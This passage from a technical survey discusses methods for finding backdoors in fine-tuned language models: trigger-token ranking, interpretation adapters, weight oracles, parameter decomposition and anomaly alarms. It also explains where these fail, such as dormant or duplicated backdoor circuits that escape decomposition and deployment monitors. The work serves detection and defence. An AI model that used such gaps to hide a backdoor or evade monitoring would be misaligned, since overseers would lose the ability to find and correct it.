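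They then ran the suspect model once for every token in the vocabulary, placing the token after a short instruction, and measured how closely the model's activations aligned with each direction. A token got a high score for a layer if it stood out from the rest of the vocabulary on any one of that layer's directions. The token's final score was its average over the first eight layers. They chose early layers because activations there still mostly reflect the current token, while activations in later layers depend more on the surrounding text.

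The next table gives the trigger's rank among 72,558 tokens, for the same backdoors and controls as in the previous section. The scores behind the last two columns use each token's embedding instead of its activations, so computing them doesn't require running the suspect model. They also compare each token with all of a layer's directions together instead of one at a time. For the two topic triggers, the table gives the best rank among several words, such as "Mozart" and "concerto".

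| Backdoor | Main method, backdoored | Main method, control | Embeddings, backdoored | Embeddings, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 811 | 106 | 1,591 | 509 |
| Whales, by string | 112 | 150 | 643 | 1,378 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Compliance, full fine-tune | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whales, by topic | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Musk | 1 | 2 | 197 | 11 |

The main method ranked a trigger word first or second for four of the six backdoors, while random directions gave ranks between about 3,400 and 19,400. For the other two, the fixed reply and the string-triggered whales, the top-ranked words were "hate" and "whale", which come from the payload. The reading matrices also receive the answer's tokens during training, and in these two models the same few words recur in every triggered answer.

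However, the trigger ranked almost as high in the controls, and sometimes higher. These models had no backdoor, but their fine-tuning data included "BadMagic" or questions about Elon Musk often enough to make them sensitive to those words. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning made the model sensitive to a word, which may or may not activate a backdoor. Fine-tuning a model without a backdoor on customer questions about a particular product would probably put the product's name near the top of the ranking.

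Khilar's decoys only partly test for the same problem. The decoys for "Quartz ledger:" were two other phrases that began with "Quartz", two others that ended in "ledger", and "Note:". "Quartz" and "ledger" therefore each appeared in three of the six phrases, while every other word appeared in one. If the phrases were equally common, a method that found the most frequent new word would also have returned part of the trigger.

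Two of Khilar's earlier experiments suggest that the statistic detects more than word frequency. In three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", raw scores against the base model ranked "protocol" first, third and fifth. The word ranked 107th in a control trained on the same phrases with honest answers, and 18,686th in an unrelated clean model. Seeing the phrases therefore raised its rank, but the backdoor raised it further. In the other experiment, the reference model had also seen the phrases. The method then recovered four of six triggers, and its two wrong answers were words from decoys. It recovered all six when the reference had not seen the phrases.

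An inspector therefore has to test the candidates, for example by adding each one to ordinary prompts and checking whether the suspect model's answers change more than the base model's. This requires running the suspect model, but only on a short list of candidates instead of the whole vocabulary.

Testing tokens one at a time can also miss a real trigger. Khilar trained the model to answer honestly after "Basalt ledger:", so "ledger" alone should not set off the payload, and an inspector would not easily guess that "Quartz" belongs in front of it. The rest of the trigger may appear further down the list of tokens. With the trigger "Deployment mode:", "ployment" and "mode" were the top two tokens in all three training runs. But that test compared the model with an honest one trained from the same random seed on the same phrases, which a real inspector would not have.

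### Models trained to describe weight changes

Researchers have also trained language models to describe what a fine-tune has learned. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 small fine-tunes of the same base model. Each fine-tune brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, in its answers, but only if the prompt began with a code containing the right three digits. They then trained a single LoRA adapter on most of these models. A fine-tune with the adapter added should name the topic it was trained on when asked. An investigator has to run the suspect model but doesn't need to know its trigger.

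On 100 new fine-tunes of a Qwen model with four billion parameters, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The score with the adapter was almost as high, at 4.66, when the trigger was an invisible space character that was absent from the adapter's training. This suggests that the adapter was not simply setting off the payload by imitating a code, which it might have learned to do because all the other triggers had the same form.

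Goel and colleagues then trained an adapter to name the three digits instead of the topic. It was wrong on all 100 test models, and the result was the same on four other base models. The adapters did no better than guessing, which would give an expected 0.5 correct answers over all 500 tests because there are 1,000 possible codes.

Goel and colleagues suggest that naming a trigger may be inherently harder than naming a payload. The model can name a payload by producing some version of a behaviour it has already learned, but to name the trigger it has to work backwards from a circuit that detects the right input. They compare this to a program that outputs "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Someone reading the program can see that it may output "yes", but not which input would make it do so. They call this explanation partly speculative. Three random digits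 are also an especially hard trigger to recover, and Khilar's method would miss them too, because it discards numbers.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a similar adapter on about 600 fine-tunes of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, covering much more varied behaviours. They tested it on nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but otherwise behave normally. The method made five guesses per model. Of these guesses, 57.8% identified the hidden compliance, with at least one correct guess for seven of the nine models, but none mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, so fine-tuning had never trained the models to write it. The same is true of most triggers, because the trigger occurs in the prompt and the payload in the answer.

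The adapter can describe some conditions. Its training examples included behaviours such as introducing errors only when asked to fix spelling, where the condition is a kind of task that the model can easily describe. But it also tends to attribute behaviours from its training set to models that do not have them. On two models trained to hide their abilities, 33% of its answers described something like this behaviour, compared with 15.8% on models that did not hide their abilities.

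Other systems take the weights as input, so they never run the suspect model. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about tiny transformers with about 2,000 parameters, such as whether they contained dead neurons. Although its training included models with harmless defects but no backdoors, its answers separated clean from backdoored models with an AUC of 0.93 for one type of backdoor and 0.81 across four types. At the setting that caught 94% of the first type, it flagged 20% of clean models. The questions concern unusual patterns in the weights, so the answers do not identify a trigger. Kabra and colleagues say the system detects correlates of backdoors, and Khilar says the same of the token statistic.

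Their other experiment suggests why reading a trigger this way would be hard. They asked the language model to predict the output of a tiny transformer's MLP block from its weights in one pass. It was right 45% of the time, no better than it could do by ignoring the MLP weights. Accuracy on whole transformers reached 99% only when the language model did one matrix multiplication at a time and ordinary code combined the results. Working out a trigger would require following several such steps in reverse.

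*LoRAcles* (2026) reports the first success of this kind with triggers. The researchers trained language models to read LoRA adapters for models of 14 and 70 billion parameters. They made as many as 100,000 adapters, each from a small set of documents, and trained the language models to answer questions about those documents from the adapters. The language models could sometimes describe semantic triggers, which depend on a prompt's meaning rather than an exact string. They also describe behaviours that the adapters don't produce, and they report only the most prominent changes, so they could easily miss a backdoor that makes up a small part of a large fine-tune.

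## How parameter decomposition splits a network into parts

In the earlier two-change example, the singular value decomposition mixed the ordinary task with the backdoor because it has to return perpendicular directions. Parameter decomposition writes the weights as a sum of simple parts that can be at any angle to each other. It searches for parts such that, on any one input, all but a few can be removed without changing the network's output.

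The weight difference in that example was

[5 0; 1.8 2.4] = [5 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 1.8 2.4]

where the first part is the task and the second the backdoor. Many other pairs of matrices have the same sum, so the method needs a reason to prefer this pair. Suppose the matrix receives two inputs, (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1). On the first, the task part writes (4, 0) and the backdoor part writes nothing. On the second, the task part writes nothing and the backdoor part writes (0, 2.4). Each input needs only one part. Both of the SVD's parts respond to both inputs, so removing either would change both outputs.

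### From whole-network parts to rank-one parts

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements for splitting a network into parts. The parts should add up to the original weights, the network should use as few parts as possible on any input, and each part should be as simple as possible. In the paper's method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, each part has as many weights as the whole network, because the weights that store a single fact, such as the colour of the sky, may lie in several layers.

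Each training step first uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters on a given input. It then adds up only the k parts with the highest estimates, runs the network with that sum as its weights, and adjusts the parts to bring the output closer to the original network's. One penalty pushes the sum of all the parts towards the original weights, and another favours parts whose matrices have few large singular values.

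The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons. But storing a hundred parts takes a hundred times the network's memory. The user also has to choose k in advance, and the method found the right parts only for a narrow range of settings. Gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a part.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three problems. Its parts, called subcomponents, are rank-one pieces of a single matrix. Each has the form UVᵀ, so it reads one direction V and writes one direction U, like one term of an SVD. A 768 by 768 matrix has about 590,000 entries, but a subcomponent of it takes only 1,536 numbers. The method trains a second network to predict how far each subcomponent can be removed on each input, instead of fixing k. It then checks those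 predictions by removing random amounts of each subcomponent, which replaces the gradient estimates.

This stochastic method solved the earlier toy problems and two harder ones that the attribution-based method could barely handle. Its disadvantage is that it splits a mechanism spread over several matrices into several subcomponents, which someone has to group afterwards. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted the method to transformers and found subcomponents of GPT-2 small that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball.

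Random removal tests typical combinations of subcomponents and can miss those whose removal damages the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) trained a decomposition of a language model using random removal. An optimiser could still find removals of supposedly unneeded subcomponents that made the model's output worse than random. The paper's adversarial method searches for such removals during training.

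### The adversarial method

The method splits each weight matrix into C subcomponents and a remainder:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ + Δ

The number of subcomponents, C, can be larger than the number of rows or columns in the weight matrix, so the method can separate mechanisms that share dimensions. The remainder Δ is the weight matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents, so including it makes the decomposition exact. It is unrelated to the weight difference ΔW.

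A separate transformer, the causal importance function, takes the activations entering every decomposed matrix as input. For each subcomponent at each token position, it returns a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means the subcomponent is necessary at that position, and 0 means that removing any amount of it should leave the output unchanged. The remainder always has an importance of 0.

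The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g = 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is. If g = 0.3, it can be anything from 0.3 to 1, and if g = 0, anything from 0 to 1. The masked subcomponents and remainder add up to a new matrix W′, and the network should give the same output with W′ as with W for every choice of r.

There are too many choices to try them all, so the training procedure samples some at random and searches for bad ones. It measures the change in output with the KL divergence D, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In the table, n is the number of token positions in a batch, N is the number of weights, and s is the sum of gᵖ for one subcomponent over all n positions.

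| Loss term | Formula | Purpose | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Average D between the outputs with W and W′, with r chosen to make it as large as possible | The output survives the worst removals | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | The same average, with r drawn at random | The output survives typical removals | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | (1/n) Σ s | Few subcomponents are important at each position | 0.0002 |
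| Frequency minimality | (1/n) Σ s log₂(1 + s) | Subcomponents that do several jobs split up | 0.0001 |
| Remainder penalty | (1/N) Σ Δᵢⱼ² | The remainder stays small | 10⁷ |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. Larger values make the optimisation easier, and smaller values bring s closer to a count of the positions where the subcomponent has any importance.

The frequency term discourages using one subcomponent for two unrelated mechanisms, which the importance term doesn't do. Suppose a subcomponent serves two such mechanisms, each at four positions in the batch. With importances of 0 or 1, its s is 8. Splitting it by mechanism gives two subcomponents, each with an s of 4. The importance term stays at 8/n, but the frequency term falls from 25.4/n to 18.6/n, which favours the split.

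An adversary that could choose r freely for each text would make even good decompositions fail. Suppose a layer has 100 unused subcomponents, each randomly adding noise of +0.01 or −0.01. Their total is typically about 0.1, positive or negative. If the adversary removes only the negative ones, the total rises to about 0.5. To stop it from exploiting chance noise in particular texts, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary carry its choices of r from one training batch to the next. In their evaluations, it must choose one r per subcomponent for a whole batch of passages.

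### Why removal has to work in any combination

A decomposition can give the right output when all its unimportant parts are removed at once and still not describe the network. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with an example that has one part for every input x in the data. That part gives the right output on x when used alone, and its importance is 1 on x and 0 elsewhere. A last part, which is never important, makes the parts sum to the original weights. The result is a lookup table of the data and would fail on any new input.

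For example, if the network has a single weight, f(x) = 3x, and the data contain the inputs 1 and 2, the lookup table has three parts: 3 for the first input, 3 for the second, and −3 to bring the sum to the network's weight of 3. On the input 1, the second and third parts are unimportant. Removing both leaves a weight of 3 and the correct output, but removing only the third leaves a weight of 6, so the output is 6 instead of 3. Requiring the same output whichever of the unimportant parts are removed rules out this decomposition.

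The stricter test also counts two parts that cancel each other as important, because removing either one alone would change the output. And it lets an inspector combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second, the network should behave correctly on either input when both sets are present.

The test seems to prevent the method from producing ever narrower parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents available, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, transcoders, the substitute networks described earlier, used more features as their capacity grew, often by splitting one feature into several.

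### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores, which hold more than half of the parameters, and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 ended up in use, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The network needed about 205 of these, or 2.1%, at each token position.

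The next table shows how well the network predicts text with different sets of subcomponents, always without the remainder. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

| What remains | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| All subcomponents, with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
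| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The remainder therefore contributes almost nothing on ordinary text. The subcomponents marked as important predict reasonably well but miss much of what the model learned late in training, when small improvements in loss took a lot of computation. Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one comparable published figure, 10%, from an experiment that replaced one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder.

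The adversarial results are weaker, because removing certain combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents changes the output greatly. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the output diverged from the original by 0.83. The divergence rose to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. The last two results are far worse than uniform guessing, since a model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would diverge by at most 10.8.

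Bushnaq and colleagues think the decomposition should be more robust than it is, but not completely robust. They suggest that it should survive the removals people would realistically make when studying or editing the model. That standard is sensible for someone editing known behaviour, but less reassuring for an inspector looking for hidden behaviour, who doesn't know in advance which removals matter.

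### A circuit and a hand edit

For the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents needed for this prediction, again testing them against adversarial removals. This left 150 subcomponents, through which they traced the two strongest paths to "her".

The first path starts at "princess", where two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to the word. The last attention layer carries information about the word's gender forward to "lost". Removing one subcomponent at the end of this path changes the model's top prediction from "her" to "his". The second path starts at "lost", where subcomponents in the third layer's MLP respond to verbs and raise the scores of pronouns that may follow.

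Without the adversary, the same search returned only six subcomponents, almost exactly those on the two paths. They gave "her" a probability of 0.895, more than the full model did. But when an adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to leave in, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the larger circuit. The six can produce the answer, but they don't include the subcomponents that suppress competing predictions. Drori found a similar problem in the pruned circuits of weight-sparse models. The larger circuit is still incomplete, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150 of its subcomponents.

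They also found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly respond to the same character elsewhere. They edited one by hand, keeping its reading direction V and replacing its writing direction U with the direction that raises the score of the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

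For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters to make the same change. An adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit, both in the surrounding text and elsewhere. One trained on ten examples had fewer in the surrounding text but more elsewhere. They admit that they chose a task for which the model had convenient subcomponents. Even so, the edit shows why an inspector would want parts like these, since one subcomponent can contain a simple conditional behaviour, with V describing the condition and U the effect.

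### How the data sets the cuts

Every subcomponent consists of weights, but the method isn't strictly static inspection, because four of its five loss terms require running the model on text. The fifth, the remainder penalty, can be computed without running it. The inputs used for this training, called the decomposition dataset, determine how the method splits the weights into subcomponents.

The matrix from the beginning of this section shows how. With the inputs (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1), the best split separates the task from the backdoor. If the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, both of those parts respond to the first input. The split that needs only one part per input is now

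[5 0; 1.8 2.4] = [5 0; 1.8 0] + [0 0; 0 2.4]

and its first part contains the whole task and some of the backdoor. The weights are the same as before. Only the data have changed, and if the data never use a mechanism at all, they give the method little guidance on where to cut it.

After decomposition, an inspector can read some things from the weights alone. In an attention layer, for example, multiplying the writing directions of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent shows how strongly the two interact. Bushnaq and colleagues calculated this for every pair in one layer, running the model only to find whether each subcomponent's activation is usually positive or negative.

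Their descriptions of what subcomponents do, however, come from text. They showed a language model up to 30 passages in which a subcomponent was important and asked it for a short label. They labelled only the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents, because the rest were active too rarely to label reliably.

### Cost, scale and disagreement between runs

The decomposition takes a lot of computation even for a small model. Training it took 400,000 steps on batches of 64 passages, or about 13 billion tokens. The layer sizes that Bushnaq and colleagues give imply that the causal importance function has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it analyses. The original model was trained on about 52 billion tokens. If computation is proportional to weights multiplied by tokens, training the importance function alone took about twice as much as training the model. Few inspectors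 could afford to do this for a large model.

Even people who worked on the method differ on how soon it can scale. In a forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Sharkey, who worked on all three methods, was later more cautious. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) explain that reaching frontier language models would take several orders of magnitude more scale, with no known answer to check the results against. The four-layer model was still the largest anyone had decomposed in full. They instead decompose only the mechanisms used on chosen inputs, which let them work on a 12-layer model.

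A commenter on the announcement also objected that the method relies on parts being important for only a few tokens, whereas the circuits most worth understanding may be active much of the time. The team replied that it had found two subcomponents that together direct attention to the previous token, each important at more than 96% of positions. It expected problems only when many circuits in one layer are active at every position, or when circuits are always active together. It was less sure that the current training could separate two circuits that are each active on a large share of tokens.

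It is also unclear whether the parts reflect the network or a particular run of the method. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions, compared with about 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. The average for whole subcomponents was only 0.28. Transcoders trained in the usual way were much more consistent, with scores of 0.61 and 0.81 for the two types tested.

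Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a network may not have a single correct decomposition. Networks learn easily partly because many weight settings work equally well, and there may also be many faithful ways to divide one set of weights. They care more that the parts pass removal tests than that they match across runs.

Some disagreement between runs is harmless. If a mechanism takes up a whole plane, two runs can divide it into different pairs of directions. If this explained most of the disagreement, grouping the subcomponents into larger components should make the runs much more similar, but it raised the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. The grouping method was rough, so this result is not decisive. For now, an inspector who finds a suspicious subcomponent should repeat the decomposition with another seed and check whether something similar appears.

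The method can also miss a mechanism that duplicates another. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce an output, the decomposition can mark one as important and the other as unneeded, and the network will still produce the output after every removal it tests. Vigouroux and Sharkey say that no version of parameter decomposition has solved this problem yet. Some of the backdoors that Khilar studied were spread over many layers doing much the same job, so removing the subcomponents that the method identified could leave such a backdoor working.

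### Decomposing gradients and weight differences

Local loss landscape decomposition, a related method, splits gradients instead of weights. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) compare the model's output on one input with its output on another input chosen at random. For each pair, they calculate a gradient, which describes how a small change to each weight would move the first output towards or away from the second. They then look for a set of directions in the weights from which any one of these gradients can be reconstructed using only a few directions.

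On toy models, the method found the expected circuits, and moving the weights along one direction mostly changed the output only on inputs that used the corresponding circuit. Chrisman and colleagues also split one attention block of a language model with eight million parameters into 100 directions. Many had a recognisable role, such as completing "Thank" with "you", but the reconstructed gradients were off by 40%. For one block of an image classifier, the error was 23%, and 40% of the directions were never used. The method assumes that the effects of small changes to the weights predict the effects of large ones, which may not hold for every circuit. Its directions also don't have to add up to the original weights, so they do not account for everything in them.

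Bushnaq and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, using their method to decompose only the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base. The base model's own mechanisms would cancel out, so an inspector would have fewer to separate. The inspector could in principle recover both a task and a backdoor even if their input patterns overlap. In the two-change example, though, the correct split depended on an input that used the backdoor without the task.

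## Whether decomposition finds mechanisms its dataset never exercises

An inspector looking for a backdoor usually has no triggered inputs, so the decomposition dataset won't contain any either. One hopeful argument is that this may not matter, because the subcomponents and the remainder add up to the original weights. The weights of a dormant circuit must therefore be somewhere in the sum, and an inspector who reads every part should find them.

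The sum is exact only because the method defines the remainder as whatever the subcomponents leave out of the matrix, so it would be exact even if the subcomponents were random. From an exact sum, the inspector can therefore conclude only that the circuit is somewhere in the file. For the argument to help, the loss terms must also collect the circuit into a few parts that contain little else. A small example shows whether the five terms that Bushnaq and colleagues published would do this. The result is derived from those terms, not from an experiment.

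### Two decompositions with the same loss

Take the neuron that fires only when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all present, and place an ordinary neuron beside it that passes on a fourth feature, x₄. The network computes

ReLU(x₄) + 10 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.5)

Suppose the decomposition dataset contains all four features, but never x₁, x₂ and x₃ together. The offset of −2.5 stays fixed, because Bushnaq and colleagues' stochastic method leaves offsets whole and always active. The method splits two matrices: the input weights [0 0 0 1; 1 1 1 0], with one row per neuron, and the output weights [1 10].

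| Weights | First decomposition | Second decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Into the ordinary neuron | One subcomponent that reads x₄ | The same |
| Into the dormant neuron | One subcomponent that reads x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | Three subcomponents that read x₁, x₂ and x₃ separately |
| Out of both neurons | Two subcomponents, [1 0] and [0 10] | One subcomponent, [1 10] |

The two reconstruction terms measure how much the output changes when the method removes unneeded parts. No input in the dataset contains more than two of the three trigger features, and a mask can shrink a part but not enlarge it. The sum of the dormant neuron's inputs therefore never exceeds 2 whichever parts the method removes, so the neuron stays inactive. Both decompositions have zero reconstruction error.

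The importance and frequency terms count how often the network needs each subcomponent. In both decompositions, it needs one input subcomponent and one output subcomponent when x₄ is present, and none otherwise, so these terms are equal too. Each set of subcomponents adds up to the original matrices, so the remainder penalty is zero for both.

The total loss is therefore the same, but only the first decomposition isolates the circuit, with one subcomponent for the condition and another for the effect. The second decomposition splits the condition into three pieces, none of which can activate the neuron alone. It also puts the output weight of 10 in a subcomponent that only passes on x₄ on every input in the dataset.

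None of the five terms distinguishes the two decompositions unless the dataset includes at least one triggered input. When x₁, x₂ and x₃ are present and x₄ is absent, the first decomposition needs two subcomponents and the second needs four, so the importance term favours the first.

The dormant weights could also stay in the remainder. This adds nothing to the first four terms but raises the fifth, the remainder penalty, which includes the sum of their squares, 1 + 1 + 1 + 100 = 103, divided by the number of weights. The dormant weights affect no other term. The penalty falls to zero as soon as they move into subcomponents, regardless of which ones.

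The reconstruction terms rule out some ways of splitting the circuit. For example, if one subcomponent contained the input weights (3, 1, 1) and another contained (−2, 0, 0), removing the second would make the neuron fire on x₁ alone. But many other splits satisfy these terms, including the one in the table.

The start of training makes a scattered result more likely. For the first 400 steps, Bushnaq and colleagues train the subcomponents on the remainder penalty alone. The subcomponents start from random values and move towards the right sum in whatever combination reduces the penalty fastest. The other terms later reshape the subcomponents that affect the output on ordinary text, but they do nothing to gather the dormant weights in one place.

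Adversarial training doesn't solve this problem, because the adversary chooses only which parts to remove, and the passages still come from the same text collection. At each training step the adversary adjusts its removals three times to make the output as wrong as possible, but no combination of removals can supply the missing trigger. An adversary that also chose the inputs would be doing trigger inversion.

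*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes a newer method that drops the remainder penalty. The researchers point out that a matrix has many decompositions and that the weights alone don't specify which parts the model uses. Their method ties each part to a feature of the model's activations and trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output on recorded text. The parts don't have to add up to the matrix, so the hopeful argument doesn't apply.

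This method works on single matrices in much larger models. In a test on one matrix of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, a language model saw five examples and had to pick the one that came from a different part than the other four. It was right 57% of the time for this method's parts and 22% of the time for the adversarial method's. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The new method may still capture half of a dormant circuit. It compares outputs immediately after each matrix, before the ReLU can set them to zero, so it detects the change that x₁ alone makes to the dormant neuron's sum. The method would therefore have to reproduce the three input weights, although probably in three separate parts, one for each feature. It would not have to reproduce the output weight of 10, because the neuron's output is zero on all the data.

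### Experiments that left inputs out

Full decompositions of toy models look more encouraging than this derivation suggests. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the stochastic method 20 subcomponents for a matrix with five mechanisms, it found all five, and the other 15 subcomponents shrank to almost nothing. Random masks keep switching unneeded subcomponents on, so any weight left in them disturbs the output. But this pressure applies only to weights that can affect the output on some input in the dataset.

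Vigouroux and Sharkey ran the closest published test of the opposite case. They applied the same method to a similar toy network with five input features, but used only one of them as data. The method described that feature correctly. In the rows for the other four, the subcomponents' weights took arbitrary values, and many unneeded subcomponents kept substantial weights. The sum of the subcomponents still contained the mechanisms for those four features, but not in a useful form.

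That test is harsher than what an inspector usually faces, because four of the five inputs were always exactly zero. In a language model, the words of a trigger may all appear in ordinary text, even though their combination does not.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also applied this unmodified approach to a 12-layer language model, using only the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The subcomponents reproduced the model's answers to both prompts. But removing any of them also considerably changed the model's behaviour on other text, so subcomponents that seemed specific to the two prompts also contained weights the model used elsewhere. In a backdoored model, some of those weights could belong to the backdoor.

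Narrow data can also merge mechanisms that the network would use separately on other text, because two mechanisms that always act together at constant strength can appear as one. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the four-layer model on the same two prompts with their own method, they found 77 subcomponents. In the full decomposition of that model, the same prompts need at least 1,708.

Bushnaq and colleagues expect that decomposing a model on a chosen subset of data would take less compute but would miss some of its subcomponents. An inspector of a backdoored model has no choice but to use a subset, because the attacker's training data included triggered examples that the inspector doesn't have.

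### Targeted decomposition

Vigouroux and Sharkey's method, targeted decomposition, explicitly sets aside every mechanism that the network never uses on the target inputs the user chooses. It puts all of these mechanisms into a catch-all part.

The method trains on two streams of text. On target inputs, an adversary can remove the catch-all, so the subcomponents have to produce the right output without it. On general text, the catch-all always stays in place. The importance penalty covers both streams but doesn't count the catch-all. Moving a mechanism into the catch-all therefore lowers the loss, unless the mechanism is needed for a target input.

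One experiment targeted CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The method found 1,638 subcomponents of the four-layer model, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model built from these subcomponents alone handled CSS much like the original, but on English text it mostly repeated "the". The original model's ability to write English was entirely in the catch-all, and nothing in the list of CSS subcomponents would have revealed it. A decomposition on ordinary text could leave out a backdoor in the same way.

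Targeted decomposition is more useful once an inspector has found the trigger by some other method. In the 12-layer model, the two Python prompts were enough to find the subcomponents that complete them with "np" and "pd". Removing those subcomponents erased both completions and left the output on other text almost unchanged. An inspector could likewise use triggered prompts as the target to locate a backdoor and try to remove it.

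The removal might still be incomplete if the backdoor has duplicates. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to perform the same copying task in each of two attention layers, and their method missed many of the duplicate subcomponents. They also found preliminary signs that the CSS decomposition had missed some duplicates. Missed subcomponents go into the catch-all, where they can keep working.

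### Reading what the data never needed

Although decomposition may not isolate a dormant circuit, it can narrow the search. An inspector can subtract every subcomponent that the network uses on ordinary text from the original matrix:

L = W − (sum of the subcomponents in use)

The leftover matrix L is the sum of the remainder and all the unused subcomponents, so it does not matter how the method divided the dormant weights among them. In the second decomposition of the example, the three scattered pieces of the condition reappear in L as the row (1, 1, 1, 0). The output weight of 10 is not in L because it is inside a subcomponent in use. The inspector would find a neuron that responds to three features together, but would have to go back to the original output matrix to see the neuron's effect.

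The inspector could then apply the singular value decomposition to L and read its strongest directions as words, as with a weight difference. This step is worth doing even if the entries of L are small. In Bushnaq and colleagues' finished decomposition, the average squared entry of the remainder was 0.0000024, so a typical entry was about 0.0015. If every entry of a 768 by 3,072 matrix has that size, the matrix multiplies the length of a matching input by about 2.4 when the signs form a single pattern, but multiplies no input's length by more than about 0.13 when the signs are random. The singular values would distinguish these two cases.

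A concentrated circuit is more likely to be in the unused subcomponents than in the remainder, because a single spare subcomponent can absorb a rank-one pattern, which lowers the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition had about 29,000 unused subcomponents, so many were available to absorb such patterns. Their cut-off for average importance was one in a million, so a subcomponent that detects a trigger found once in two million tokens would also count as unused, even though the dataset contained the trigger.

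The circuit an inspector has to find in L may be small. *LLM Forensics* examines the Gaperon models, whose developers trained them to switch from English to another language after certain trigger words. The trigger activates language abilities the models already have. A decomposition on ordinary multilingual text should find those abilities, leaving only the link from the trigger to the switch in L. The inspector could look for this link by multiplying L by the subcomponents in use, to find directions in L that read one subcomponent's output and write to another's input. Some matches would be interference weights, and others would belong to harmless facts too rare to appear in the data.

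### Raising an alarm when an unused part becomes necessary

A decomposition could also help after deployment, when a trigger may first appear. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags outputs that a model produces through unusual internal processes, even if the outputs look normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) distinguishes it from backdoor detection, which usually assumes that a rare word or pattern causes the behaviour. When Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, announced the attribution-based method, a reader suggested using it for mechanistic anomaly detection, and a reply that seems to come from the team welcomed the idea.

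The simplest alarm based on subcomponents would go off whenever the network needs one it has never needed before. As with Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, its false alarm rate falls as it processes more traffic. For the four-layer model, which has 38,912 subcomponents, the chance of a false alarm after a million conversations is at most 38,912 in a million, or about 3.9%.

However, this alarm depends on the causal importance function, which is trained on the same dataset as the subcomponents. In the stochastic method, a small network predicts a subcomponent's importance from how strongly the input matches that subcomponent's reading direction. For the isolated dormant subcomponent in the example, the match is 0, 1 or 2 throughout training, and the correct importance is always 0. The trigger produces a match of 3, and training does not determine what the network predicts for that value. If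 it still predicts 0, the alarm does not go off.

A second check would catch this failure. The inspector runs the model once in full and once with only the subcomponents that the importance function marks as necessary, then compares the outputs. If the function wrongly gives the dormant subcomponent an importance of 0, the full model adds 5 to the output and the reduced one adds nothing. The check misses the circuit if every piece of it is inside subcomponents that the same input needs for other reasons.

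It would also need a high threshold, because the reduced model predicts even ordinary text noticeably worse than the full one.

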